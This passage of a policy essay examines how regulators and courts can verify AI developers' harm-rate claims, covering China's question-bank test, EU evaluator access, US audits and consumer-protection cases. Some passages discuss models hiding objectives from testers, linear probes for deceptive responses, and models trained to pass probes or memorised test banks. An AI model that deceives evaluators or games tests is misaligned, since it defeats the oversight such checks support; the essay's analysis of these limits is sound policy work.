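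The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Those records would have been more useful than any summary for checking a harm rate. Lawmakers then rewrote the Act to resemble California's law, and the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, centres on published safety frameworks and transparency reports. The original wording is still a good model for other legislatures, because it requires companies to preserve the evidence without making them publish anything dangerous.

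### Fixing the test: China

China's authorities go further and specify a test with a pass mark. A cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the same basic scheme. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but companies have strong reasons to follow it because they need a security assessment before they can offer many generative AI services to the public.

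The provider has to build three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the test | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of responses acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The general bank covers 31 kinds of risk. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. An unacceptable response is therefore often one that no Western laboratory would count as harmful. Apart from its criterion for unacceptable responses, the design has some good features. The third bank stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The provider also has to check samples of the general test by hand,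 with keywords and with a classifier, and reach 90% on each check.

A service passes the general test with up to 100 unacceptable responses out of 1,000. If it has exactly 100, the 95% Wilson interval for its true failure rate is 8.3% to 12.0%. A pass at the threshold therefore doesn't show that the service fails less than 10% of the time on similar questions. The table gives the chance of passing for several true failure rates, assuming independent questions and a perfect judge.

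| True failure rate | Chance of passing once | Chance of at least one pass in three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 9% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 89% |
| 11% | 17% | 43% |
| 12% | 3% | 8% |

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, an authority would have to allow at most about 84 failures instead of 100, and know how many samples the provider had tried. The test reliably excludes very bad services, but it can't separate good from mediocre ones, since a model with a 2% failure rate and one with 8% will both nearly always pass.

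The refusal test is less precise because it is smaller. A model passes if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. If it answers 15, the interval for the true rate is 3.1% to 8.1%. A model that wrongly answers 7% of such questions has about a one in ten chance of passing.

Errors by the classifier that grades responses can distort a measured failure rate more than chance does. If the classifier catches 80% of unacceptable responses and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 11.4%. If it catches only half and wrongly flags almost none, the true rate is about 20%. The manual check guards against such errors if the reviewers grade more accurately than the classifier.

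An overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the more serious risks, so a sample of 1,000 may include about 25 on each. A model could fail every question on three of those risks and still pass easily.

The biggest problem is that the provider knows the questions in its own bank. Suppose a model gives unacceptable responses to 30% of new questions, but its developer has trained it to answer 70% of the bank perfectly. The model will fail only 9% of the questions in the bank (0.3 × 30%) and will pass the test 88% of the time. The standard encourages frequent updates to the bank, but these help only if the new questions aren't rewordings of old ones and the developer doesn't train on them before the test.

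An authority can deal with this by keeping its own secret questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese officials were also testing companies' models themselves. With 300 secret questions, the model in this example would produce about 90 unacceptable responses, compared with the 27 expected from the company's own test. That gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Fixing the method in law limits a company's freedom to choose a flattering judge or criterion. Two companies' results still aren't comparable, because each company builds its own test bank. A common secret bank held by a third party would make them comparable.

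### Requiring an outside check

The EU's code expects outside evaluators to take part in testing unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company has to justify either exception in its Model Report. It must also provide any available reports from the outside evaluators and let them keep control over publishing their findings, within existing confidentiality agreements.

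The Commission can also run its own tests. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* permits this either to assess compliance when requested information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' statements.

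The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives these evaluators better terms than most outsiders have had. They may get access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the same levels as the company's employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep private test prompts out of the company's records.

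The conflict-of-interest rules are also stricter in one respect than the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, because they consider contracts with any provider, including competitors of the company under test. The Commission must look back at least 12 months, so it might not have to treat an expert who left a laboratory two years ago as conflicted under this rule. Experts must also declare their interests, which may reveal older ties.

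In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028. How useful these audits are for checking harm rates will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor checking whether the invented company followed its own safety plan might read none of the responses and confirm only that the company ran 1,000 prompts in March, as planned. Another might rescore a sample of the responses. Because both would count as audits, an audit report needs to state which levels of replication the audit included.

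California's AB 1405 would create a public registry in which AI auditors would enrol. Clients and journalists could use it to find out who conducted an audit and whether anyone has complained about them. Enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor understands prompt selection or errors in judging responses, and people could easily mistake it for a licence.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with access to the test logs could establish a lot about a harm rate. But a signatory could appoint one with a narrow remit and keep the findings private, and the government would have no obvious way to object. The accord's most practical effect may come indirectly,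 through consumer protection law, which may apply if a company falsely advertises that it meets the accord's terms.

### Punishing unsupported claims

Consumer protection law applies to many companies that the AI laws don't cover. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement the AI makes up.) The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

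By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations found to claim a rate that low with 95% confidence. If its reviewers caught only half of such errors, it would have needed 600,000. It would also have needed a clear rule for which hallucinations counted as severe, since an incorrect date might be harmless in one record and dangerous in another.

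Under the settlement, Pieces must either define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The settlement did not include a fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. No court decided whether the rate was accurate.

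If a company reported "harmful in 2% of red-team tests", the disclosure duty would require it to define "harmful" and explain how it calculated the percentage. The explanation should include the number of attempts and how the company combined the results. The duty might not cover the source of the prompts, and it wouldn't force the company to publish them. Customers would still be able to see, for example, that 2% was the share of prompts that produced one harmful response in ten attempts.

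The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Workado's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general content had found 53% accuracy, and that the underlying model had been developed for academic text. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

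A company could make a similar mistake with harm rates by measuring a 2% rate on plain requests in English and then using it to sell a tutoring product to schools in several countries. Even if the figure is correct for the test, it could be unsupported for the product. The FTC also requires companies to have support for a claim when they make it, so a company can't advertise 2% first and run a proper test after a regulator complains. Under the agency's long-standing policy on advertising, an objective claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true.

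The comparison is limited because both outcomes are settlements that bind only the company involved, and other courts don't have to follow them. They also concern marketing to customers, whereas a company might argue that a system card is a technical document, particularly if it lists the test's weaknesses. "Significantly safer" is also harder to disprove than 98% because it has no number attached. But a harm rate copied from a system card into a sales presentation looks much like the Pieces figure.

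SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The good-faith exception would probably protect a company if the judge it used to score its tests turned out to be less accurate than it knew, but it would be much less help to a company that ran five tests and published only the lowest harm rate.

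### When a harm rate reaches a court

In US federal courts, an opponent can usually introduce a company's internal report as evidence against it, even if the report wasn't damaging when it was written. It is harder for a company to use its own 2% harm rate as proof of safety. The company may have to show that the figure comes from a reliable routine record, or call a witness who can answer questions about the test.

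Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific evidence, allows courts to consider the method's known or potential error rate. For an automated judge, that means its sensitivity and specificity. An expert who can't say how often the automated judge was wrong, or where the prompts came from, is likely to be challenged.

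As with the Meta report in the New Mexico trial, an unaudited figure may be better evidence of what a company knew than of how often its product causes harm. In a dispute over advertising, it can show that the company had only a weak basis for its claim. If the rate itself is in dispute, a court can require the company to hand over the prompts and logs under a protective order, which keeps them from the public but lets the other side's expert rescore the responses.

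### What the rules ask for and what tests can show

A regulator that gets every log it asks for might still draw the wrong conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that many rules call for evidence of things that tests of a model's outputs can't establish. They call this the audit gap and define it as the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can currently get, measured on a five-step scale. The lowest step is querying the model, and higher steps include reading its documentation and inspecting its internal workings.

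They argue that tests of behaviour are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to measure its robustness within stated limits, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or isn't deceiving its testers. A model that hides an objective during a test gives the same responses as a model without one. If a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden objective, and both kinds of model are equally likely to pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 5%.

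*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can put limits on a model's rate of misbehaviour only under the conditions they cover. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by UK AISI in which a score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. Since behaviour can be this sensitive to phrasing, a regulator should be cautious about extending a harm rate to untested conditions.

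The logic is sound, but the evidence that laws demand the impossible is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 laws, standards and policies and found a gap in almost all of them, but they checked only four against the primary text. Article 55 requires companies to test models in order to find and reduce risks, and SB 53 requires summaries of assessments. Neither expressly requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu read that requirement into SB 53 and give the law their worst rating, even though they classify the evidence it accepts as ordinary tests and documents, which evaluators can check. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

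The paper's recommendations are sounder than its ratings. It proposes that laws separate claims that tests can support from claims about hidden properties, and specify what each kind of evidence can establish. A harm rate belongs mostly in the first group. An auditor can check the claim that "this system gave harmful responses to about 2% of requests like these, in this configuration." But a regulator would be wrong to treat that rate as an assurance that the model has no dangerous tendencies.

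For hidden properties, the paper suggests a voluntary trial of methods that examine the model's internal activity. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In earlier research, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such results would still be hard to use if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. The paper acknowledges that a developer could train the model to pass the probe's check, and that some of the paper's proposed checks are not yet practical on the largest models.

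### Opening an inquiry, setting priorities and granting clearance

An unaudited harm rate is enough to justify opening an inquiry, because a mistaken inquiry does fairly little harm and the inquiry can produce the missing evidence. A regulator doesn't need a reliable estimate to ask why a company's rate for self-harm doubled between two releases, why it disappeared from the latest system card, or why a contractor's figure is five times the company's own. Under Article 91, the Commission needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, but doesn't have to prove a violation first.

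Stronger measures require more evidence. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. A company's own report of a high failure rate could help justify such an order if it concerned the released version and the failures were severe, but a percentage from an unidentified product could not.

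When deciding which companies to inspect first, a regulator should compare each company's results with its own earlier results on the same test, and give priority to products with many users, severe failures or large gaps in their disclosures. Always starting with the highest self-reported harm rates would penalize companies that test harder and encourage others to use easier prompts. In the invented example used earlier, the same model had a harm rate of 2% with one mix of prompts and 8% with a more adversarial one. A low rate reported without its methods shouldn't lower a company's priority for inspection.

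To grant clearance, a regulator needs to be confident that the true harm rate is below some limit, and an unaudited percentage can't provide that confidence. Suppose the regulator would accept a rate of up to 3%. The invented company's bare "2%" appears to pass. The fuller version of its report, with a checked judge and an interval of 1.0% to 4.1%, doesn't clearly pass because the interval extends above the limit, even though the company has disclosed far more. A regulator that compared only the headline percentage with the limit would reward the company for disclosing less.

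The regulator can correct this by applying its limit to the top of the plausible range and assuming a realistic bad case for anything the company leaves out. With no information about the judge, it might assume that half of the harmful responses went unnoticed, which raises the 2% to about 3.8% before allowing for chance. The company could then lower the estimate by having people label more responses. Before clearing a model, the regulator should also have someone independent rescore those responses and run new prompts on the version customers will get.

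Clearance should also be limited to what the test covered. A good result for single requests in English, with the filters on, might justify releasing that configuration to adults in English-speaking countries, but not removing the filters or giving the model tools. The EU doesn't grant this kind of approval to general-purpose models. A company sends the AI Office its Model Report and can then put the model on the market, so it can't present the regulator's silence as a finding that the harm rate was correct.
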